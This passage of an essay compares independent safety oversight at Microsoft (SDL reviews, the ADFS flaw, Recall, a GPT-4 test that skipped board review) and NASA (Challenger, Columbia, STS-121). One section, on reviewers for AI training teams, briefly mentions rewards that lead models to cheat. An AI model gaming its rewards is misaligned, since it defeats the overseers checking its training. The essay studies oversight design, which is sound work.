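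Part of the difference is automatic, because running a champions programme earns points. BSIMM counts creating or growing a group of champions, training them and spotting new ones as separate activities. In the fifteenth edition, assessors found these at 67, 41 and 9 of 121 companies, according to the scorecard in Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*. If the same 67 companies earned all of these points, each gained an average of 1.7. Scores in that edition most often fell between 31 and 40. A 25% advantage over a company scoring 36 would be nine points, and nearly two of them could come from the programme itself.

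The other seven points could have many causes. Black Duck, which now runs the survey, notes that companies with higher scores generally have older security programmes and are more likely to have been assessed several times. A company that has worked on security for ten years has had more time to recruit champions and to adopt everything else on the list.

Weir, Migues and Williams also found, in the earlier data, that the more security staff and champions a company had, counted together on a logarithmic scale, the more activities its central group carried out. The correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.56 for the central group's size alone. The relationship explains about 48% of the variation, which is the square of the correlation, not the 69% they report. They had not predicted the relationship, and it is partly circular because the activities they counted include building up a group of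 champions.

They nevertheless advise companies to make their group of champions as large as possible. That may be good advice, but the data cannot establish it, because the companies chose to pay for an assessment and confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking the calculations. At least half of the 211 companies had no champions in their most recent assessment, so a company could run a substantial security programme without them. A fairer test would be to introduce champions in a randomly chosen half of a company's teams and have outside testers count the serious flaws in every team's next release.

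### When the champion's manager owns the deadline

A champion usually reports to a line manager in the product team, who has a say in the champion's pay and promotion and whose deadline suffers if the champion wins an argument late. One engineer told Tahaei and colleagues that privacy work was not part of his job, so it did little for his career, recognition or pay. He had left a previous employer because he disagreed with the privacy side of a project he was assigned, and a resignation like that leaves the project with one less critic.

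Even advocates of the role do not present it as a check on releases. Beckers and colleagues describe champions as enablers who keep security "from becoming a blocker for product release". Champions can do that by getting flaws fixed early, which helps everyone, or by helping a doubtful product ship. Their manager may reward both equally, since the product ships on time either way. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, champions can have real authority over a design because they know more about its risks than their manager does. They lose much of that authority once the manager understands the objection and decides to ship anyway.

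The best argument for champions is that shaping the design early makes a veto at the end less necessary. Replacing full card numbers in a log with four digits takes an afternoon in the first week. If the security team discovers the log just before launch, it must choose between delaying the launch and accepting a known risk. The engineers' accounts of early reviews support this argument. An early compromise can also remove a danger without a public fight.

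Early cooperation with a development team may depend on there being a check at the end. A former privacy architect told Tahaei and colleagues that if a team let his group work with it on its design, the group would reduce the documentary evidence the team needed to pass a privacy audit. Without the audit, he would have had less to offer in exchange for early involvement. The arrangement also carries a risk, because an auditor who asks for less evidence relies more on the judgement of someone who helped design the product.

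A company can protect champions without giving them a veto. The central team could write part of their performance reviews, and product managers could have to answer their objections in writing. Some checks work without anyone having to object. Another engineer in the same study described an automated tool that stopped developers from merging code with a severe vulnerability, although whoever sets its threshold can still weaken it. Punishing teams for privacy problems may do more harm than good. One champion warned that it makes developers secretive. This fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that people withhold information they expect a superior to use against them.

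### A champion in a model-training team

Nobody seems to have published a study of security champions in a team that trains AI models. The closest documented arrangement is Anthropic's 24-hour check on Mythos Preview, but its testers were a temporary group advising on one decision. OpenAI has merged safety into research, which brings safety staff closer to the work but can also give them the same bosses as the people they check.

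An equivalent of the software champion would be a researcher who reviews training tasks and rewards before they enter a run. During a month-long freeze on changes to its training tasks, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of them for faults, which suggests that such a reviewer would find plenty of problems. The job would be harder than in software because training teams have no similarly settled list of the ways a reward can lead a model to cheat. The consultants in Türpe and colleagues' study could sort their 56 vulnerabilities into 22 categories from a public catalogue. The champion would therefore need the central safety team's help to test suspicions, access to logs and snapshots, and enough computing time to repeat a test.

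Early review is also more limited for models than for most software. Engineers can inspect a plan to log card numbers before anyone writes the code, but some of a model's behaviour appears only during training or use, as happened with Mythos Preview. A champion would have to stay with the model through those stages and be able to reach someone outside research who can stop it. Because a run continues while people argue, the champion might also need the right to pause it briefly, and a research leader and a safety leader would both have to agree before it resumed.

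An AI developer could test whether security champions help by slipping, say, 50 deliberately flawed tasks into the queues of several training teams, only some of which have a champion, and counting how many each team catches before training starts. It should also record what happens after each warning, because if a champion finds 40 of the flawed tasks but persuades the team to remove only ten, giving the champion more training won't fix the problem.

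## Microsoft: security reviews, product deadlines and deputy security chiefs

From 2004, Microsoft assigned most of its product teams an advisor from a central security group, and a product could ship only if the advisor approved it or senior executives stepped in. This gave advisors a formal power over releases that security champions, who are volunteers inside product teams, lack. Microsoft published the rules, so outsiders can compare them with what happened when security conflicted with a deadline or a contract.

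### The 2002 halt

In January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told employees to choose security whenever it competed with new features. According to Redmond Magazine's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (2002), the company planned to stop work on new operating system software for all of February, send 7,000 programmers to security training and search all of Windows for flaws. Fisher's *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (2002) puts the number of engineers at 8,500. In a newsletter quoted in Washington Technology's *Microsoft spent $1 million on Windows' security study* (2002), Gates wrote that the halt took almost two months and cost more than $100 million.

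Microsoft also postponed its next server system, later released as Windows Server 2003. It said the security work was the main reason, though the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2002) thought other development problems might have contributed.

The chairman ordered the halt, so it does not show that the security group had the authority to stop work. Lipner and Howard, who both worked in that group, acknowledge in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005) that the security reviews of 2002 disrupted product schedules and would have been much harder without support from top management.

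To make the change permanent, the group wrote the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security tasks for every stage of a product's development. Lipner recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, approved it in less time than the agenda allowed and refused to discuss it further. The SDL took effect on 1 July 2004. Naraine reported in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (2005) that it was mandatory for about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped.

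### Advisors, the bug bar and the final review

At the start of a project covered by the SDL, the team got a security advisor, whom Microsoft staff called a "security buddy". The advisor helped the team plan its security work and stayed with the project until release. The advisor saw the design early, as a champion would, but did not report to the product manager. The central group was deliberately small, so advisors were supposed to help product teams solve their own problems.

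The team then negotiated a bug bar, a document that ranks flaws by severity and sets how severe a flaw must be to block the release. In Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, the most severe server flaws are those that allow a network worm or an unavoidable takeover of the machine. The advisor had to approve the bar and could make it stricter. Under Microsoft's *Phase 1*, part of a 2012 version of the rules, nobody may relax the bar as the release date approaches. Microsoft (2010) told developers that an attacker will exploit a flaw even if the developers found it a week before a deadline. Agreeing on the bar early also helps because the team does not yet know which flaws it will want to excuse.

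Near the end, the central group held a Final Security Review to judge whether the product was ready for customers. Reviewers checked the threat models and the results of security tools, and attacked the riskiest components. Howard explains in *How Do They Do It?* that they also rechecked bugs that developers had marked "won't fix", in case some were really security flaws.

Microsoft's *Phase 5*, from the same 2012 rules, describes what happened when a team could not meet a requirement. Suppose a tester finds a flaw above the bug bar five weeks before release, and the team wants to ship on time and fix it later. The team can ask the advisor for an exception. If the advisor considers the risk tolerable, the product passes and the flaw goes on a list for the next release. If not, the advisor cannot approve the product and the team cannot ship it.

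The team can still appeal by writing a report with the advisor that sets out the risk and the business reason for accepting it. The report normally goes to the executive in charge of the business unit and the executive responsible for security across the company. The advisor therefore has a veto that senior management can overrule, and an appeal leaves a written record of the risk. The rules do not specify which executive prevails if the two disagree, and the business unit's executive is also responsible for the product's revenue.

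A team that shipped without the sign-off, or falsely claimed that the SDL did not apply, automatically failed and was reported to executives. But the security requirements applied only to the final release. A team could release an alpha or beta version to the public before meeting them, as long as it had met the privacy requirements.

Lipner and Howard report that the review significantly affected the default settings of Windows Server 2003. Neither their paper nor the 2012 rules gives a count of refused approvals, exceptions or appeals, so it is hard to tell how often advisors prevailed when a product team resisted.

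Timing may have weakened the final reviews. In 2005 the final review took place two to six months before the software was finished, but the 2012 rules recommended holding it four to six weeks before release. That may be enough time to repair a bug but not to replace a bad design. Final reviews suit cloud services even less, because those services change continuously. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) acknowledges that the move to the cloud and faster development forced major changes to the bug bar and threat modelling. For Microsoft's online services, *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment* describes a security manager and a privacy manager verifying a list of tasks before each release.

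### Did the SDL reduce the number of flaws?

Microsoft published several comparisons of products built before and after the SDL. The Windows figures come from Naraine and from Microsoft's review of its progress in 2005. The company later publicized figures for SQL Server, its database product. Microsoft says SQL Server 2005 was one of the first products to go through the SDL from start to release.

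| Older and newer product | What Microsoft counted | Time after release | Older | Newer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Security bulletins | 1 year | 62 | 24 | −61% |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Vulnerabilities | 2.5 years | 84 | 49 | −42% |
| SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 2005 | Vulnerabilities | 3 years | 34 | 3 | −91% |

The SQL Server result fits a blog post that a user of the product wrote at the time. SQLServerCentral's *The First One* reports the first published vulnerabilities in SQL Server 2005, nearly three years after its release.

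These differences are large, but the SDL was not the only thing that changed. Windows Server 2003 inherited much of its code from Windows 2000. Outsiders had been reporting flaws in that code for three years, and Microsoft could repair them before the new version went on sale, so some of the drop would have happened without any new reviews. New code pushes the number of flaws back up, because it brings flaws that nobody has looked for yet.

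Lipner and Howard tried to avoid comparing different products by comparing SQL Server 2000 with itself, in the 24 months before and after an update that followed a security review. But the number of flaws found can fall simply because fewer remain. If a product starts with 40 flaws that outsiders could find, and they find half of the remaining ones every two years, they will find 20 in the first two years and ten in the next two, a drop of 50% without any improvement in how the company works.

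Bug counts also depend on how hard people look for bugs, which can change for reasons unrelated to a product's quality. When Oracle, Microsoft's rival in databases, advertised its software as "Unbreakable", researchers took that as a challenge. In Computerworld, two analysts questioned the value of bug counts when Microsoft used them to promote Windows Vista. One of them, John Pescatore, who also doubted that a CISO's reporting line matters, thought it more important to know what attackers were targeting and how painful the patches were.

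NCC Group's *Which database is more secure*, an outside comparison of Oracle and SQL Server, is more favourable to Microsoft. It names the SDL as by far the most important reason for SQL Server's low number of bugs since 2002. It argues that Oracle kept repeating basic mistakes while Microsoft applied the lessons of each flaw to later development. Repeated mistakes are better evidence than a raw bug count, because extra attention from researchers could raise the count but would not by itself explain why a company makes the same error twice.

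Microsoft also counted its own flaws. It decided which reports deserved a bulletin, and one bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities. The company's total fell from 72 bulletins in 2002 to 45 in 2004, but in 2003 it began releasing patches monthly, which gave it a reason to combine them. The choice of measure matters too, and the two Windows comparisons did not count the same thing. If they had, Windows Server 2003 would have had 25 flaws in the 18 months after its first year, compared with 22 for Windows 2000, and the whole improvement would have come in the first year. The mismatch rules out that conclusion, but the 61% figure probably overstates how much the SDL helped.

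Microsoft's own staff varied in how much they claimed for the SDL. Howard wrote that every product touched by it had roughly 50% to 60% fewer security defects. In his paper with Lipner, he was more careful, calling it "premature" to make conclusive claims. A contributor to USENIX's *Musings* (2020) wrote that the 2002 effort "didn't work", because users still had to install patches constantly, though he accepted that some things had improved.

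The SDL probably made Microsoft's software safer, but the counts do not show how much of the benefit came from the advisor's power to withhold approval, because the SDL also introduced compulsory training, automated code scanning and threat modelling. The security group considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the SDL. The group saw the attacks during the final review as a check on readiness and a poor way to find flaws.

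### A login flaw that nobody had to fix

In 2014 Microsoft moved the central group, Trustworthy Computing, into its Cloud and Enterprise division. Scott Charney, who led the group, wrote in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014) that he had designed the change himself. He wanted quicker decisions and closer contact with the engineers building the cloud. The group kept its company-wide responsibility for the SDL, but it now belonged to a division whose products it had to review.

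About two years later, a dispute began over a product that customers were already using. In 2024 ProPublica published the account of Andrew Harris, a Microsoft security specialist who had found a weakness in Active Directory Federation Services. This program let people sign in once and then use almost everything they needed for work, including cloud services. An intruder who had broken into a customer's own server could steal a private key from the program, forge sign-in tokens and enter the customer's cloud accounts as any user, leaving little trace.

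Harris took the problem to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that decides which reported flaws the company needs to fix. Its staff declined to act because an attacker would first have to get into the customer's server. They considered this the "security boundary", a term that former employees said had no formal definition at the time. The executive in charge of security for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, oversaw the centre.

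Harris then asked the product's managers to tell customers to turn off the single sign-on feature until Microsoft had a permanent fix. According to Harris, a manager objected that a warning would alert attackers. The manager also said that the change would make federal employees sign in a second time to reach cloud services, without the smart cards that government rules required, and could cost Microsoft a Pentagon contract worth billions. Single sign-on was also a selling point against Okta, a competitor. Harris recalled that the manager called the refusal a business decision rather than a technical one.

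Outside researchers publicly described the same weakness in 2017, and Harris raised it again without success. He left in August 2020. Four months later, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had exploited the weakness in the SolarWinds attack, a large espionage campaign against US agencies and companies. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the feature, as Harris had proposed.

Much of this account depends on the memory of one man, Harris, who now works for a competitor. Three former colleagues told ProPublica that they remembered him complaining about the decision at the time, and a New York police official confirmed that Harris had warned his department. Microsoft did not dispute the findings, but said its assessment had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. Other researchers who heard about the weakness in 2017 also dismissed it, which gives that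 defence some support. Brad Smith, the company's president, told Congress that attackers had used the technique in only 15% of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then.

Even if the technical judgement was reasonable, the people who made the final decision had a stake in it. Former staff told ProPublica that product managers earned promotions and pay by releasing features, and that the response centre had too few people to handle the hundreds or thousands of reports it received each month. Harris said there was "no place to go", and he could not force a decision by anyone independent of the product.

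The final review could not help him either, because the product had already shipped. An advisor can refuse to lower the bug bar, but that has no effect once another team decides that a problem is not a vulnerability. That decision also keeps the problem out of the company's vulnerability counts.

### The 2023 email intrusion

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. It accessed the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organizations, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government's panel for investigating major cyber incidents, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable.

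The hackers forged sign-in tokens with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put this off because of unforeseen problems with securing its consumer account systems. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but another flaw let the hackers use it to get into business email. The State Department noticed the intrusion through a log available only to customers who paid for a premium service. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

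The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and traced the failure to decisions that gave too little priority to security investment and risk management. It found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. It also criticized Microsoft for not correcting a public statement about the cause until March 2024, although the company had admitted in November 2023 that the statement was wrong.

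Like the login flaw, this was a failure in a running service, so a veto over new releases would not have removed the old key. But staff cannot retire old keys while they are building features. The board therefore suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider putting security ahead of feature development until they had made substantial improvements, much as Gates had done in 2002.

### Deputy security chiefs and executive pay

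Microsoft started its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023 and expanded it after the board's report. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees to "do security" whenever it conflicted with another priority. By April 2025 the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months into the initiative, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025).

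The main change to the organization chart was the appointment of deputy CISOs. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* describes one for each engineering division and for key security functions, all reporting directly to the CISO, Igor Tsyganskiy. The deputies form a Cybersecurity Governance Council. A deputy can therefore work closely with a division while someone outside it judges the deputy's performance. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative* reports that all 14 deputies had completed a risk inventory by April 2025. In November 2025, Microsoft announced three more deputy functions, including one for European regulation.

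The deputies help Microsoft's CISO see what is happening in each division, which reporting to the chief executive does not do by itself. They resemble the SDL's advisors, but they cover a division's existing services as well as its new releases. Someone like Harris could now approach a security executive who does not work for the product's managers. That deputy would still need the authority to overrule the managers, or at least to make them accept the risk in writing. Microsoft describes the deputies and a central risk register as ways to enforce accountability, which does not necessarily include the right to block a release.

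Senior leaders review the initiative's progress every week, and the board receives a report every quarter. Smith told Congress in June 2024 that security would also determine a third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's bonus. The effect on pay may be modest. Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus for the 2024 financial year because of the security failures and received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have received. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, mostly because of share awards, according to Microsoft's proxy statement.

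Microsoft's latest progress report, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), lists three objectives at their target, three near completion and 12 at significant progress. In April 2025, five of the 28 objectives were near completion and 11 had made significant progress. If the list still has 28 objectives, ten have not reached the "significant progress" stage. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant sign-in methods protect 99.97% of its user-device pairs, and that default settings keep 83% of its software build pipelines from fetching unapproved packages.

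These figures describe protections that would make another intrusion harder, but they come from Microsoft itself, and none measures how many releases a deputy CISO delayed or changed. Critics have doubted that the commitment will last. In February, Nadella (2026) announced in *Updates in two of our core priorities* that Hayete Gallot, who had run customer experience at Google Cloud, would replace Charlie Bell as head of security. A week later, Uren (2026) argued in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future* that Microsoft now cared more about selling security products than about making its products secure. One appointment is weak evidence for that claim. Gallot reports to the chief executive, so if Uren is right, Microsoft changed its priorities without changing the reporting line.

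### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024, less than three weeks after Nadella told employees to put security first. The Windows feature took a screenshot every few seconds and stored the text in a searchable database. Microsoft planned to ship it on new computers on 18 June, switched on by default. Security researchers who tried early versions found that malware running on the computer could copy the database, and one published a tool that did so.

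On 7 June Microsoft made Recall optional, added encryption and required users to prove their identity before searching. On 13 June it withdrew Recall from the launch, saying it wanted feedback from volunteer testers first. Testers got it in November 2024, and a general release followed in April 2025.

The timing suggests that outside criticism stopped the launch, since Microsoft had already announced a date and changed the design only after researchers published their findings. Internal reviewers may have contributed, because the 2012 rules would have required a final review at about the time of the announcement. But a review that late would have been a poor substitute for threat modelling during design, when someone should have asked what a thief could do with a record of everything on the screen. According to Microsoft's introduction to the 2012 rules, they also advised against turning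 on by default any feature that fewer than 80% of users would use, though nobody could have known what share would use this one before it shipped.

Researchers could stop Recall because they could get it before the launch and demonstrate the flaw on an ordinary computer. Outsiders are less likely to be able to do that with an AI model that a company is still testing privately.

### The board Microsoft shared with OpenAI

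Microsoft had a separate check for OpenAI's models, which power many of its products. The two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had bypassed the board. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of its Bing search engine in India, using a then unreleased version of GPT-4, without the board's approval. He also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users.

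Microsoft at first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. It later told the newspaper that it had looked further and found that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The company confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but said the board approved it later.

By Microsoft's own account, the model reached members of the public before the board had considered it. A small test may still need approval, because a model can behave badly towards a small group of users too. The SDL had a similar gap, since product teams could release a beta before meeting its security requirements. Approval given afterwards comes too late to protect the people in the test, and if reviewers reject the model, they have to withdraw something their colleagues are already using.

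It is unclear whether the board still operates. A joint board could exist alongside OpenAI's own rules, which leave the decision to its chief executive or a delegate. But Microsoft's approval would then be required by its agreements with OpenAI, which the two companies can renegotiate.

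## NASA: independent engineers and the decision to launch

NASA's disputed launches are much better documented than Microsoft's Bing test in India, which outsiders learned about because a former OpenAI researcher spoke to a newspaper. Official investigators questioned the participants in NASA's disputes and published their testimony. NASA's safety offices once worked under the managers whose hardware they checked. After 2003, the agency set up independent engineers whose budget those managers do not control.

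### The night before Challenger

In 1986 NASA certified a space shuttle for launch through four levels of review. Contractors signed first, at Level IV, followed by project managers at NASA's centres (Level III), the shuttle programme manager (Level II) and the head of space flight (Level I). Morton Thiokol built the solid rocket boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster's segments. From December 1982, NASA classed this seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In 1985, after a flight returned with unexpectedly deep erosion in a similar seal, Marshall placed a formal constraint on later launches. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger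 Accident* (1986), managers at Levels I and II knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers.

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past some of them, leaving jet-black grease between the rings. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned that colder rubber would be stiffer and would seal the joint more slowly.

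Thiokol and NASA discussed the problem in a teleconference that evening. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

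Hardy's promise gave Thiokol a veto in practice, but its managers surrendered it. They asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about 30 minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague argued with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided, without polling the engineers, to recommend the launch.

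The call shifted the burden of proof from the people who wanted to launch to those who objected. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove it, because gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F and Boisjoly had no data to quantify his concern. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, remarked that such proof was impossible, since five of the seals did not fail.

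The warning also went no higher than Level III. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, told the commission that he decided not to take it to the programme manager, although his deputy had suggested doing so. Mulloy spoke to the programme manager at about 11:30 that night about the booster recovery ships and, briefly, ice at the launch pad, but did not mention the discussion with Thiokol. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known of the 53°F recommendation. He was speaking with hindsight, but Thiokol's advice had at least persuaded Hardy to hold off until Thiokol withdrew it.

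Nobody thought to invite safety staff to the teleconference, and the team managing the countdown had no safety representative. The Rogers Commission found that the safety offices at Marshall and Kennedy Space Center worked under the organizations they were supposed to check. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director of science and engineering, whose deputy was Hardy, so a safety officer on the call might have had to contradict his own boss's deputy. At headquarters, one member of the chief engineer's staff spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

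### Columbia and the board's remedy

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. A 1.67-pound piece of insulating foam had fallen from the external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that budget cuts had again left the safety organization short of people, independence and authority. The shuttle programme it was checking also funded it. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, which amounts to stop-work authority, but the board found that this description "did not reflect reality". Safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better.

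The board wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters. In a passage quoted on NASA's Columbia page, it wrote that the authority should have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. Board member Stephen Turcotte explained why, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Several of the authority's proposed powers, which Spaceflight Now reprinted, correspond to failures that the Rogers Commission had found 17 years earlier.

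| Power the board proposed | What happened without it before Challenger |
|---|---|
| Be the only body that can waive technical standards | The booster manager waived his own project's launch constraint six times |
| Decide what counts as an anomaly | The booster project did not log O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports reached Level II |
| Analyse trends | Nobody noticed that damage to the main booster seals had gone from one case in nine flights to more than half of flights |
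| Independently verify launch readiness | No safety staff took part in the teleconference or the countdown decisions |

NASA put the new authority in the chief engineer's office. In a report carried by SpaceRef, the task group that monitored the shuttle's return to flight concluded that this met the board's intent. SpaceRef also carried criticism that NASA had concentrated on the board's list of recommendations and missed chances to change how the organization behaved.

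### Two votes against launching Discovery

In July 2005, Discovery flew the first mission after the loss of Columbia, and a one-pound piece of foam broke off a wind deflector on its fuel tank. NASA removed the deflectors. The greatest remaining concern was the ice/frost ramps, the foam around 37 metal fittings on the tank. A new ramp design failed in the wind tunnel, so managers decided to fly the old one on Discovery's next mission, STS-121, and on a few more flights while engineers worked on a replacement.

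*Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) explains why engineers rated the hazard from ramp foam "probable/catastrophic". The largest piece known to have come off weighed 0.09 pounds, but computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away, enough to cause catastrophic damage if one hit the worst possible place. The rating made STS-121 the first shuttle flight with a system formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

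Wayne Hale, the programme manager, thought the risk was too great for him to accept alone and referred it to NASA's leaders. They debated it at a two-day flight readiness review, which ended on 17 June 2006. In the final poll, chief engineer Chris Scolese and chief safety officer Bryan O'Connor voted "no-go", while everyone else on the review board voted to fly.

O'Connor and Scolese recorded their votes on the readiness certificate. Each added a handwritten note saying he did not object to the flight, because damage from the foam would threaten the vehicle but not the crew. The astronauts could shelter in the International Space Station until another spacecraft collected them.

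NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, set the launch for 1 July and explained his decision to reporters the same day. He said that "advisors advise" and the administrator has to decide, according to SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). He accepted that the flight put the shuttle programme at risk, but not the crew. He wanted to finish the space station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010, and he doubted the "probable" rating because ice/frost ramps had not destroyed a shuttle in 114 flights.

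The argument about flight history depends on what "probable" means. Harwood explains that the engineers meant probable over about 100 flights. If that means an even chance, the risk on each flight is about 0.7%, and a run of 114 flights without a loss would happen 45% of the time, so a clean record is weak evidence against the rating. Griffin took "probable" to refer to the next 16 flights. With an even chance of a loss over 16 flights, a clean run of 114 would happen less than 1% of the time. Griffin's objection was therefore sound on his own reading but did little to refute the engineers. Even on the engineers' reading, the 17 or so flights that NASA still planned would carry a combined risk of about 11% of losing a shuttle this way.

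Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, as both sides would have expected of a single flight.

### What independence achieved

The votes neither delayed the launch nor changed the ramps. But before the launch, an objection with two senior officials' names on it reached the person with the final say, whereas the 1986 objection had stopped two levels below the top. O'Connor said he voted "no-go" partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Griffin then had to defend the risk in public, so anyone could check his reasoning.

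Griffin's decision was in effect a risk acceptance, and the two officials could only advise him once he was in the room. A dissent at a readiness review would normally have led to a second review at a higher level, but Griffin attended the first one, so O'Connor had nobody left at NASA to appeal to. Griffin was also responsible for completing the space station, which exposed him to the schedule pressure that the two officials' independence had protected them from.

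This dissent was also fairly easy to overrule, because both dissenters thought the crew would be safe. Griffin said he would have had to think harder about the flight without the station as a refuge. But O'Connor acknowledged that a shuttle sent to rescue the crew from the station would have to fly with the same ramps, because NASA would have no time to redesign them. The review does not show whether Griffin would have overruled the two dissenters if they had thought the astronauts were likely to die.

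### How deviations became normal

Independent staff can object to a danger only if they recognize it. Sociologist Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, explains how a whole organization can stop recognizing danger. In her account, NASA's managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. When a flight came back with damage the design did not allow for, engineers studied it and found a reason to consider it tolerable, and NASA flew again. Each safe return seemed to confirm their reasoning, so they came to expect the damage. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

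The O-ring records fit her account well. In February 1985 a Marshall review predicted that erosion in a booster's nozzle joint would reach at most 0.070 inches on the main ring and 0.004 inches on the backup. A flight that April came back with 0.171 inches of erosion on the main ring, more than twice the predicted maximum, and 0.032 inches on the backup, eight times the maximum. Marshall imposed its launch constraint but kept flying. Managers told the head of space flight that testing the seals at higher pressure would reduce the erosion. The Rogers Commission later concluded that the higher pressure had probably caused the erosion by blowing holes in the protective putty.

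Even Boisjoly had accepted some of this damage. One of his charts from the night before the launch gave the reasons for continuing to fly, and he told the commission he had been comfortable with them in normal temperatures. A safety officer who had worked with the same data might have agreed, whoever employed him. In 1983 Johnson Space Center's own safety director proposed the change that stopped many safety problems from being reported to Level II.

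The Rogers Commission described a similar progression, in which managers failed to recognize the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. But it put more blame on Marshall's managers for keeping problems to themselves. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

Normalization explains why O-ring damage did not ground the shuttle during 1985 better than it explains the decision made the night before the launch. By then Thiokol's engineers had recognized a danger outside their experience and said so, and their managers overruled them. STS-121 suggests that independence can also counteract normalization. Ramp foam had been falling off for years, yet NASA's engineers now rated it an unacceptable risk, and two independent officials refused to approve the launch. But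 this was three years after foam had destroyed a shuttle. A stricter test would be whether independent staff still object after ten years without an accident.

### Technical authority today

NASA's governance handbook (2023) describes three technical authorities: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. NASA appoints and funds them separately from the programmes they oversee. A programme manager who wants to accept a safety risk needs the authorities' formal agreement that the risk is acceptable. If the risk is to human life, the people who would bear it, such as astronauts, must also agree. The manager then formally accepts the risk and remains responsible for the outcome.

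The authorities also rule on requests to waive their technical requirements. NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, an older guidance document, states that a programme must follow their direction on these requirements unless it appeals. They therefore have a veto, which more senior officials, and ultimately the administrator, can overrule.

Someone who disagrees with a decision can file a Formal Dissent. Both sides first write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, then present the dispute together to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal all the way up to the administrator. A manager who overrules the dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to more senior officials. This procedure could have helped Boisjoly, because his objection would have gone up the hierarchy in his own words. Marshall's director heard on the morning of the launch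 that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F. But his managers told him the matter had been resolved, and he saw Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch.

Dissenters must give a clear and sound rationale, and "vague or unyielding opposition" is not enough. This requirement discourages frivolous appeals, but it may also discourage an engineer who sees a real danger and cannot yet quantify it.

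Under the handbook, the administrator delegates engineering and safety authority through the associate administrator, who in 2023 also oversaw the directorates that run missions. NASA (2026) announced in May that these directorates would report to the administrator instead, and that the associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also serve as chief engineer. Kshatriya should be more independent of the missions now that he doesn't oversee them. But if the 2023 chain of delegation still applies, engineering disputes get one less level of review, because the chief engineer and his superior are now the same person.

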